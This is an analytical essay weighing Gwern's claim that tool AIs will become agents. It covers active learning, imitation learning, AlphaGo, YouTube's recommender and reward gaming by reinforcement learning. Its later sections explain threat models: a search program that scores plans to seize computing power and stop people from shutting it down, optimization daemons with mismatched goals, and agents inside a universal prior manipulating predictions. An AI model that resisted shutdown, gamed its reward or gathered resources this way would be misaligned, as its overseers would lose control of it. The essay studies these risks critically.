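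Dasgupta turned this into a general measure. Roughly, $\rho$ is the fraction of the remaining disagreement between candidate answers that a reasonably available question is sure to eliminate, and the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $1/\rho$. For thresholds, $\rho$ is 1/2. Suppose instead that the material fails only within one band 0.01 wide, which could be in any of 100 places. A test that misses the band rules out just one place, so $\rho$ is about 0.01. The engineer needs about 50 tests for an even chance of finding the band, and no choice of tests does better. If the band is 0.2 wide, around five random tests will probably hit it, and binary search can then find its edges quickly. The same range, from $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to $1/\varepsilon$, appears when the learner must find a straight boundary between two classes of points in the plane. High dimension alone does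 not remove the gain, because the exponential saving remains in any number of dimensions if the boundary passes through the centre of evenly spread data.

In these hard cases, human help can matter more than choosing better questions. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) compares a helper who only labels the points the learner asks about with one who can also give a counterexample to a proposed set of rules. For bands on a line, help that includes counterexamples can be exponentially more powerful. For example, a materials scientist who remembers one failure could save the engineer most of the search.

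Wrong labels also shrink the gain. One false answer permanently sends a simple binary search into the wrong half, and *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that the method works badly with even a little noise. A learner can compensate by repeating tests, but the number of repeats depends on where the noise is. In *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017), the number of queries still grows only with powers of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the easiest noise condition. When labels become less reliable closer to the threshold, where binary search makes its queries, the paper's bound on the number of queries grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

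Suppose that even the best available rule gets a fraction $\eta$ of cases wrong, and the learner wants to come within $\varepsilon$ of that rule's error rate. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) gives a worst-case lower bound on the order of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels for active learning, against $\eta/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary supervised learning. With $\eta = 0.1$, the saving is a factor of about ten, whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or 0.0001. In the noiseless case, the saving would grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrank. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that some saving of this kind is available for every class of rules, which earlier general results had not established. So Gwern is right that choosing data helps very generally, but with imperfect labels the typical saving is a constant factor rather than an exponential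 one.

None of this requires a system that acts without approval. A program can print "test 0.5 next" and wait for the engineer. Active learning even reduces the number of requests a person has to approve, from about a hundred to seven in the example. Its disadvantage is that the requests must be made one at a time, since each depends on the last answer. If a test takes a year, binary search takes seven years, while an engineer who can run 100 tests at once finishes in one. Slow human approval lengthens every round, which gives an impatient owner some reason to automate the requests. But that is the economic argument again, and automating the requests doesn't change how much the system learns from each label.

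### When small errors compound

Acting matters more directly when a system has to make many decisions in a row. Gwern cites Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which found that a system trained only on an expert's behaviour can do quadratically worse as time passes.

The problem is that the expert's records cover only situations the expert got into. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, and in situations like those it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. Sooner or later it drifts toward the edge of the road. The good driver was never there, so the program has no examples of how to get back, and it may go on making mistakes until the end. Over $T$ steps, the extra cost can reach $\varepsilon T^2$. If errors did not lead to further errors, it would be about $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$,

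$$\varepsilon T^2 = 10 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \varepsilon T = 0.1$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a program that is lost from then on loses the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$$

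which comes to about 4.9 steps for the same numbers. The program has only a 9.5% chance of making any error at all, but when it does, it loses about half the run on average.

Gwern's example is the game of Go. Programs that learned only from human games can have serious difficulty with strategies so bad that people don't play them, such as copying the opponent's moves. An agent that had explored, or had trained against an adversary, would have met such positions before.

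The standard remedy is to let the learner make its own mistakes and have the expert correct them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method that does this. The learner acts, the expert records the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples so far. In tests on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods. If the learner has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$ the bound is 0.1 in the example, and with $u = 5$ it is 0.5. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, so that even the expert could not recover,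 $u$ is about 100 and the bound is back at 10.

The two bounds also define $\varepsilon$ differently. In the quadratic bound, it is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, and in the DAgger bound it is the error rate in situations the learner encounters, which may be harder. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee its performance with finite data and that labelling every state takes substantial expert effort.

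Later theory considerably weakened the case for interaction, then restored part of it. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that when nothing learned in one state carries over to another, querying the expert does not improve the worst case, because the learner still knows nothing about states it never visited. They also found that plain imitation solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after a single demonstration. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra showed that imitation from fixed records can achieve an error that grows only linearly with $T$. This requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner that uses one shared rule for all steps and can represent the expert's rule, and training with logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to the expert's action. Without further assumptions, interaction cannot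 improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to the total reward available.

The remaining case is a learner that cannot fully represent the expert, which is common when a small model learns from a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) that interaction helps in this case. A learner that can query the expert along its own path needs to represent only how good each action is, which may be much simpler than the expert's exact behaviour. In general, that is not enough for a learner with fixed records. Their interactive method beat both DAgger and methods based on fixed records, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. If actions are continuous, like steering angles, error can grow faster than quadratically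 with the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a lower bound that grows exponentially.

Gwern's use of the quadratic result was fair in 2016, but the result now seems to describe certain learners and training methods rather than a general disadvantage of tools. It also applies mostly to systems that make long sequences of decisions. When a program sorts chemicals one at a time, its errors don't affect its later inputs. A program that writes a long plan does carry its errors forward, because each sentence depends on the ones before, but it can learn from an expert's corrections to its own drafts without ever carrying out a plan.

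### What counts as an action

Gwern extends the argument from data collection to almost everything a neural network does by sorting "actions" into levels. The innermost level is attention, which lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others. Some networks also control how long they compute. A network trained only for accuracy would compute for as long as possible, so designers penalize it for each extra round. The outermost level consists of experiments in the physical world.

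| Level | What the system chooses | What changes outside the computer | Can a tool do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which inputs to focus on, what to look up in memory, how long to compute | Nothing | Yes |
| Training | Which examples to study, how large an adjustment to make | Nothing | Yes |
| Data selection | Which label or experiment to ask for | Somebody runs a test | Yes, by asking |
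| Network design | The number of layers and other settings | Nothing | Yes, within a fixed computing budget |
| Environment | Which move to make, which experiment to carry out | The thing under study | Only through a person or in a simulator |

The last two columns, which are not Gwern's, contain the main objection to the argument, which is that choosing where to compute is not acting on the world. A network that uses attention to read an X-ray and displays a diagnosis is still a tool, because a doctor decides what to do about it. Most of the performance gains Gwern cites come from the inner levels, so a tool's builder can get them too.

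The objection is that the argument uses "action" in two senses. In the evidence, an action is any choice that affects the result, but the conclusion that tools will lose to agents and cannot keep people safe requires an action to be a change made to the world before a person has agreed to it. Evidence that choice improves learning therefore supports the conclusion only if the choices that help are ones a tool must leave to people.

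Gwern anticipated some of this, arguing that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. There are only layers, and the more of them the algorithm can model and control, the more it can do; it is "actions all the way down". The layers may well form a continuum, but an owner can still see whether a program's output goes to a screen or to a motor, and the tool proposal depends on that difference. It is also doubtful that each added layer of control brings a comparable gain. In one of Gwern's own examples, from queueing theory, joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues cuts the longest expected delay dramatically compared with joining one at random, while choosing among three or more improves on that by only a constant factor. If learning is similar, a tool with a few well-placed choices may get most of the benefit.

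A better reply is that the outermost level is different and does matter. Gwern considers a robot arm that has to learn to grip. A grip takes a long series of precise motions, so a large file of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, and a program that studied the file would have no success to learn from. More random data would not help it much. An agent can try its best guess, see that it came slightly closer, and try again from there.

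This seems right but incomplete. The arm needs trials, but people can keep control of them. If the trials are few and slow, a person can approve each one. If there are many, the system can often run them in a simulator, as a Go program does when it plays against itself, without affecting anyone outside the computer. Tools are at a real disadvantage when a task needs very many quick trials on something no simulator reproduces well, perhaps handling soft objects or persuading strangers. Gwern concedes that adding choices at every level makes systems harder to build, can require much more computation, and may use more data or less. He still expects these systems to perform better in the end than systems without those choices, by a margin that grows as tasks get harder. Even when a task needs many quick trials that can't be simulated, an owner could let the system explore in a closed laboratory,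 then use what it learned in a program that only displays recommendations.

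## Did machine-learning results up to 2018 favour systems that act?

Most of the experiments behind Gwern's performance claim kept exploration inside computers. They are good evidence that trial and error can produce strong systems, but much weaker evidence that a strong system has to be free to act. The best-known results from 2016 to 2018 all used reinforcement learning, but the learners acted on very different things.

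| System | What it tried during training | What the trials affected | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | Moves in games against itself | Nothing outside the computer | A program that can play a move or just recommend it |
| Neural architecture search | Designs for neural networks | Nothing outside the computer | A tool, such as an image classifier |
| Device placement | Ways to divide a network's work among processors | How long those processors took | A plan that an engineer can inspect before using |
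| YouTube's recommender | Videos to show to users | What people watched | An agent, in that nobody approves each recommendation |

### Go

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, compared imitation with practice almost directly. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best system from any other research group. They then made a copy of the network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the copy's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The copy differed from the original only in this extra training, and it won more than 80% of its games against the original.

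Without looking ahead at all, the copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% of its games against Pachi, but the copy started from a different network, so self-play may not account for the whole difference.

The results are more mixed for the full AlphaGo program, which combined its networks with tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The imitating network worked better than the stronger self-play network for suggesting moves to explore. Silver and colleagues thought this was because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Self-play helped more with judging who was winning. They used supervised learning to train another network to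 predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the reinforcement-learning network had played against itself.

Gwern overstates the role of self-play in saying that it took AlphaGo from professional to superhuman strength. Without search, AlphaGo's networks were only about as good as the strongest earlier Go programs, which played at a strong amateur level. AlphaGo needed search as well as its networks to beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

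AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a better test because it used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and used tree search to choose each move in games against itself. They then trained its network to predict both the moves that the search selected and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

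That score overstates the effect of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the team trained different designs on the same games, two design changes each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. To separate the two effects, the team also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games. This player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training.

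This result supports Gwern's point that human records can limit what a system learns. It gives less support to the claim that agents will be better at prediction. Although self-play produced the better player, the network trained on human games by supervised learning remained better at predicting human experts' moves and who would win professional games. For a tool meant to forecast what people will do, that may matter more than playing strength.

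Search made a huge difference too. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Under the usual Elo formula, the version without search should win a fraction of its games against the full program equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(5185-3055)/400}} \approx \frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

The gap is clearly enormous, though the formula is probably unreliable at that size. Search evaluates possible moves without playing them, so a tool can use it just as well as an agent can.

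Once trained, AlphaGo plays equally well whether it places the stones or displays its choice to a person who places them. In one informal game, it predicted a reply that Fan Hui did not play, and he said afterwards that he preferred the predicted move. For Go, training by self-play was very valuable, but the trained program did not need to act without approval. Go is an unusually easy case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. A system would learn much less about a real patient or economy by practising on a simulated one.

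### Designing networks and placing them on hardware

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller generated a description of a network, including the size and number of filters in each layer. A program then built and trained that network, and tested it on images it had not trained on. The controller's reward depended on the network's accuracy on that test, so over time its designs scored better.

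They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They trained 12,800 networks designed by the controller, and the best had an error rate of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a leading human-designed network, had an error rate of 3.74%, and a newer version had 3.46%. Zoph and Le did not consider the newer version an exact comparison, because it used a parameter-saving method that their search did not. But the lead over the older version was only 0.09 percentage points, or nine of the 10,000 test images, so it is fairer to say that the search matched human designers on this task than that it beat them.

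The results for language were stronger. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the controller's design reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best previous model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The controller also found better designs than random search did, which suggests that learning from earlier trials helped. But the experiment required a lot of computation. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), it used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours. The survey describes reinforcement learning as "very prominent in the early days" of the field.

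Here the gain came from searching over designs, and the finished products were tools. A CIFAR-10 classifier labels a picture and stops, whether a person or a program designed it. The gain fits Gwern's claim that treating design as a series of decisions can improve performance. It also means that someone who owns only the finished tool can benefit from the improvement.

*Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that came closer to learning by acting on the physical world. A large neural network consists of thousands of operations, and engineers have to decide which processor should carry out each one. Spreading the operations out lets them run at the same time, but moving data between processors takes time. The system proposed arrangements, timed them on real processors, and learned to favour faster ones.

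On a translation network running on four GPUs, the learner's best arrangement took 3.92 seconds per training step, compared with 4.73 for the experts' arrangement. Full training took 165.73 hours instead of 229.57. For an image classifier, the learner found an improvement with four GPUs but not with two. It found none for a language model, where it put everything on a single GPU, as the simplest baseline did.

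Finding an arrangement took 12 to 27 hours, with up to 20 controllers that each directed four or eight workers. With 20 controllers and four workers each, even a 12-hour search would use 960 worker-hours. The new arrangement saved 64 hours on a training run, so it would take about 15 runs to make up for that search time. That could easily be worthwhile for a company that trains similar networks repeatedly.

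The learner had to take real actions here, since earlier software that relied on estimates did badly. But a bad action only made a program run slowly or run out of memory. The result was a list of which operations go where, which an engineer could review once and use for months. Requiring approval for the final list would have taken almost no effort, though requiring it for every trial would have been impractical.

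### YouTube's recommendations

Of these cases, YouTube's recommender is the strongest example of an agent that affects people. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes training part of it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. That part chose candidates from millions of videos, and another model ranked them before users saw them. The reward reflected activity such as watch time over the next 4 to 10 hours, and videos that users did not click earned nothing.

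Even this system learned mostly from records. It could not try a new policy and immediately see the results, so it trained on logs of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had done. Those logs are biased, because a video that earlier recommenders rarely showed has had few chances to earn a reward. The remedy was to multiply the weight of each logged example by

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

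where $\pi$ is the probability that the new recommender would show video $a$ to a user in state $s$, and $\beta$ is the estimated probability that the earlier recommenders would have shown it.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. Suppose the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new recommender learns to choose item $i$ with probability $i(11-i)/220$. It chooses the best item less than 5% of the time and each of the two middle items about 14% of the time. With the correction, it learns to choose the best item every time. A correction like this can therefore recover a lot from records of another system's choices, provided the records include the good options.

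The team then tested three changes on real users.

| Change | Compared with | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include data from partly randomised recommendations | Training without such data | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correct for what earlier recommenders had shown | REINFORCE without the correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjust for showing several videos at once | REINFORCE with the standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

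These percentages cannot be added to give a total gain because each improved system became the baseline for the next test, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Only the randomised recommendations measure the benefit of exploring, which was small. But just 5% of users received them, and the team expected a larger gain from using them more widely.

All three tests compared one version of REINFORCE with another, so none shows how much better REINFORCE was than the supervised system it replaced. For that, Gwern relies on a 2019 talk by the paper's lead author, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The lead author attributed the gain to considering the later effects of recommendations, which a system that only predicts the next video ignores. A simulation in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*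 (2019) supports that explanation. The best system that planned for a whole session improved on random recommendations by about twice as much as one that considered only the immediate reward. Planning ahead also did better in a live experiment on YouTube.

Gwern presents YouTube as a case of an agent replacing a tool, which is true if "tool" means a product of supervised learning. But the change did not remove a human from the loop, because nobody had been approving the old system's recommendations one by one. The difference was that the new system also chose its recommendations for their effects on people. In the talk, the lead author said that it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content.

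Agency did help the system here, which is worrying because its reward came from the same people whose behaviour it was shaping. But this is weak evidence that free exploration is necessary. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) learns entirely from logs, with no access to its environment during training.

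### Irpan's case against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was still very unreliable in 2018, even if it was the way to build more capable systems. Alex Irpan collected its failures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He worked on robotics and had been using these methods at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

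Irpan complained that reinforcement learning needed too much experience. A leading program for Atari video games took 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach typical human performance on games that most people pick up in minutes. He also found it unstable. When he trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers, three runs failed. He found supervised learning far less sensitive to small changes in its settings. For classifying images, he recommended starting with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

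Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit flaws in its reward. Researchers at Salesforce used it to raise a supervised summarisation model's score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The score went up, but the summaries became disjointed fragments, and Salesforce chose a different model. Gwern's essay recommends optimising an overall reward directly when no standard training target captures what people want. The Salesforce result is a good reason to doubt that this reliably gives them what they want.

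Even some of the successes relied mostly on supervised learning. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to choose the layout of image classifiers, but the classifiers themselves learned from labelled pictures. The translation network that Mirhoseini and colleagues sped up, by using reinforcement learning to arrange it on hardware, learned from pairs of English and German sentences. Gwern could reasonably reply that this is what he would expect, since he argues that adding decisions at more levels improves the whole. But the gains from those added decisions were modest compared with what supervised learning had already achieved in vision and translation.

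Irpan's evidence, however, weakens the link between reinforcement learning and high performance more than the link between agency and high performance. He preferred other methods for many problems, but several of those methods also produce agents. Examples include robots that plan their movements with a physics simulator, and Atari programs that search through possible futures in a copy of the game. Boston Dynamics' robots also act, and they used classical control methods.

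Irpan also listed conditions that made reinforcement learning more likely to succeed, including nearly unlimited experience, a way for the system to compete against itself, and a clear reward that it could not game. Go meets all of these, and he called AlphaGo "an unambiguous win". In architecture search, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted and reflected even a one-point improvement in accuracy. Unlimited experience usually comes from a simulator or another closed setting, so the conditions that favoured reinforcement learning in 2018 were mostly ones in which a system could learn without acting on the outside world.

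Irpan found only two practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, both at Google: data-centre cooling and a service for designing image classifiers. He had also expected to find recommenders but believed that other methods still dominated there. His list went out of date ten months later, when the YouTube paper appeared. About two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems it raised. The advances included methods that need less experience and methods that learn from a fixed batch of records. The latter help people who build tools as much as anyone else.

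Gwern accepts part of Irpan's argument, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This is easier to defend than the claim that agents learn everything better.

### Language models since 2018

Gwern kept revising the essay, so its current version mixes evidence from different years. Gwern could cite AlphaGo in 2016 and Zoph and Le's paper at the very end of that year. The results on device placement, AlphaGo Zero and YouTube came later, as did the essay's comments on language models.

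Language models were the biggest challenge to the performance claim. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection. This is called self-supervised learning because the text itself provides the correct answers. GPT-3 did not choose its data or run experiments, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. This kind of training produced the most broadly capable systems anyone had built, although in Gwern's terms it should have produced a limited tool.

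Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only from recorded text, and responded that imitation learning is also a form of reinforcement learning. This is true in a technical sense, because a system can learn a policy from records of other people's actions. But it makes the claim that agents outperform tools much harder to test, because if predicting text from a fixed file counts as reinforcement learning, there are hardly any supervised tools left to compare agents with.

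Later results gave Gwern's argument more support. Developers began to train language models further with reinforcement learning, first using human ratings and then using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Training on these problems greatly improved the models' reasoning and their ability to finish long tasks. Irpan had suggested something similar in 2018, when he listed reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step" among the plausible futures for the field. The first AlphaGo had been trained in the same order, by imitation and then by practice.

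The human ratings had a weakness like those Irpan described. Gwern notes that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong, so a model can earn a high reward without being right. Problems with checkable answers avoid much of this, but they also need less contact with the world. A model can attempt a proof a thousand times, or test a program on an isolated computer, without affecting anyone. As with Go, the training involves much trial and error, and a person can still decide what to do with the result.

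Many current models can also use a search engine or run code while they work, and this often improves their answers. Comparing a model's scores with and without such access is about as close as a standard benchmark comes to testing Gwern's claim. But a higher score with access would not necessarily count against tools, because Karnofsky's tool could also run a calculation or read a web page, and neither changes anything that a person would normally want to approve. The owner of a tool would be at a disadvantage only if the gain came from actions like sending emails or changing a live database, which exam-style questions do not require. On a task like repairing a company's server, a model that can't act will fail by definition unless somebody carries out its advice. For such tasks, the useful comparison is between the model working alone and the model advising an engineer, taking into account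 the engineer's time and the consequences of any mistakes.

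## Can a system built to answer questions contain a planner of its own?

Bostrom's objection to tool AI was that a program able to answer very hard questions would have to do a lot of searching and planning, and that some of this could be dangerous even if the program's only job was to report a result. An engineer who reviews the program's advice sees only what it displays, and by then the calculation behind the advice has already run without anyone approving its steps.

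### Bostrom's two points of failure

In the "Tool-AIs" passage of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first considered why ordinary software is safe. Programs often fail to do what their programmers intended, but they are too weak for the failures to be catastrophic. If they are safe only because they are weak, they are a poor model for a safe superintelligence. Bostrom granted that a spreadsheet also seems safe because it doesn't want anything. Besides arguing separately that the economy would need general intelligence, he answered by considering how people would have to build a much more capable program.

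In traditional programming, the programmer understands a task well enough to write out every step. Nobody can do that for a task like curing a new disease. For such a task, the programmer can specify what counts as success and have the machine search for a solution that meets the criterion. Bostrom saw no existential danger in the weak searches of 2014, but he expected trouble in two places once searches became powerful and general.

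One risk is that a search returns a solution that meets the criterion but that nobody wanted. If a user asks for a plan, gets one with a hidden flaw and follows it, the result is the same as if the machine had acted. Human approval prevents this only when the person can recognise the flaw.

The other is the way the program runs its search, which could go wrong as follows.

1. A programmer gives the program a criterion for success and a deadline.
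2. There are far too many candidates to check, so the program first plans its search: where to look, what data to gather, and how to use its computing power.
3. It scores these work plans by how likely each is to produce a solution in time.
4. The best-scoring plan turns out to begin with acquiring more computers, or with getting rid of people who might interrupt.
5. The program carries out this plan as part of its calculation.

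Karnofsky's display step does not help here, because it applies only to the final answer.

A small calculation shows why such plans could score well. Suppose each candidate has a probability $q$ of being a solution, the machine can check $n$ candidates before the deadline, and there is a probability $r$ that somebody switches it off first. The chance of success is

$$(1-r)\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

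If $q$ is one in a million, $n$ is a million and $r$ is 10%, the chance is about 57%. Tripling the computing power raises it to 86%, and preventing the interruption as well raises it to 95%. Both steps improve the score, even though the criterion does not mention computers or people.

The danger arises only if the program's work plans include actions outside the calculation, such as buying servers, and the program can predict fairly accurately what those actions would do and has some way of carrying them out. A chess program that chooses which line of play to examine next cannot choose to buy servers, because its options are all lines of play. Bostrom recognised that prediction was a serious obstacle. He thought a program would probably need a model of the world about as rich as a normal adult's, and that more computing power alone would not make up for the weaknesses of existing algorithms.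 Today's language models come much closer to having such a model. Whether the program can carry out its plans depends largely on its owner, who can fix its computing budget and keep it off the internet.

Bostrom concluded that it may be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one appear by accident. A well-designed agent would keep its values separate from its beliefs. Inspectors would then know where to find its goals, and could predict roughly what it would try to achieve without knowing everything it might learn.

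That is a sensible preference if people can build such an agent. But nobody can locate where a large neural network stores its final values, whether it was trained to act or to answer questions. A goal that people can inspect may also be the wrong goal. So Bostrom's conclusion is a good reason to want more transparent designs, but a weak reason to prefer the agents that developers know how to build.

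### What the evolved circuits did

Bostrom's examples of unexpected solutions came from experiments that used an evolutionary algorithm to design electronic circuits. The algorithm starts with random designs, tests them, and makes new designs by combining and randomly changing the ones that scored best.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used this method to look for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, but no clock or outside timing components. This was hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. The algorithm tested 50 designs per generation on a real chip, at five seconds each. None of the initial designs showed any ability at the task, but after about 4,100 generations the best design did it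 without visible error.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Several mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The experiment that Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) aimed to produce a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without capacitors. If a circuit's output had strength $a$ and average frequency $f$, its score was

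$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where $k$ is a constant and the fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured. Circuits at or below 60 Hz scored only $a$. Layzell had included $a$, which rewards a strong signal even if it is just noise, because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance and the search needed something to build on.

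Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits didn't oscillate properly but scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output whose frequency kept changing.

The radio earned its score without producing the desired oscillation, although Bostrom wrote that it had produced it. This makes it a better example of his point about unintended solutions. His statement that other circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them is more misleading, because it suggests that they responded to being watched. Bird and Layzell report that these circuits used the oscilloscope as an electrical path to zero volts and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. In a simulation, a simple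 resistance could replace the oscilloscope.

The experiments show that a search can meet its criterion by means that its designers thought irrelevant. They also show that a wiring diagram can leave out influences on a circuit's behavior, which should worry anyone who plans to contain a powerful system by isolating it. But they are not evidence of hidden planners. The circuits did not represent the laboratory or predict the effects of picking up a radio signal. The algorithm made random changes and kept the ones that scored well, and it did nothing to gain more computing power.

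Bird and Layzell also argued that new kinds of sensors like this would be practically impossible to evolve in simulation, because a simulated circuit can exploit only the interactions that the experimenter programmed. A tool that tests its ideas on a model of the world is similarly limited during the search. But it can still exploit mistakes in the model, and its user may discover those mistakes only after acting on its advice.

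### When a search produces another optimizer

Bostrom's hidden planner is part of the program that runs the search. But a search could also find a planner and keep it because it performs well. Yudkowsky's *Optimization daemons* discusses this possibility in an article for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016 and notes that Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on a mailing list in 2003.

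The standard example is the human brain. Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, and some of those genes built brains that could plan. Selection kept the brains whose goals tended to help people reproduce. Then people began to share what they learned, and their abilities grew so quickly that their circumstances changed. Pursuing the same goals no longer reliably led to reproduction. People who use contraception, for example, pursue goals that evolved because they led to reproduction, while avoiding reproduction itself.

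The same thing could happen in AI if a training process found a planner whose goal went along with a high score during training. The process would keep the planner because of the score, and the mismatch would appear only in new conditions. Arbital calls such a planner a "daemon" and proposes that at least one of the following should hold wherever people or machines apply optimization:

- The optimization is too weak to create a daemon, and people can reliably know this.
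- The system under optimization is too simple to contain one.
- The AI doing the optimization understands the problem well enough to avoid creating other reasoning systems.
- Any reasoning system that it does create has the same goals and safety properties, including the same off switch.

The article described the optimization in all systems of its time as apparently too weak to produce a planner, though it expressed less confidence that people could know this. It also said that a three-layer network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons was probably too simple. Neither assurance covers today's large language models, because developers train them very heavily and a model can carry out long calculations by writing text and reading it back. The other two conditions apply to an AI that designs other systems, so when a company trains a network, its staff have to provide the safeguards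 themselves.

The brain proves that an optimization process can create a planner whose goals differ from what the process optimized for, but we can't estimate from one case how often this happens. Evolution took billions of years with nobody inspecting the results, whereas developers can test a network and retrain it. But they also deliberately choose tasks that reward planning, which probably makes planners more likely.

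### Agents inside a perfect predictor

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a stranger argument about a predictor that has no criterion except accuracy. It concerns the universal prior, a mathematical ideal of prediction. To predict a sequence of data, such as the signal from a camera, the ideal predictor considers every possible computer program. A program that is $L$ bits long starts with a weight proportional to

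$$2^{-L}$$

so a program that is ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The predictor discards programs that disagree with the data so far and predicts whatever the rest, by weight, say will come next.

Christiano argued that agents could influence these predictions.

1. The predictor gives each program unlimited time to run.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them.
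3. A civilisation in one of these universes could work out that a predictor somewhere might be running it, and that people might be relying on the predictions for important decisions.
4. It could try to make its program's output match the data that those people have seen.
5. Once its program had enough weight, it could change the output at an important moment to influence what they do.

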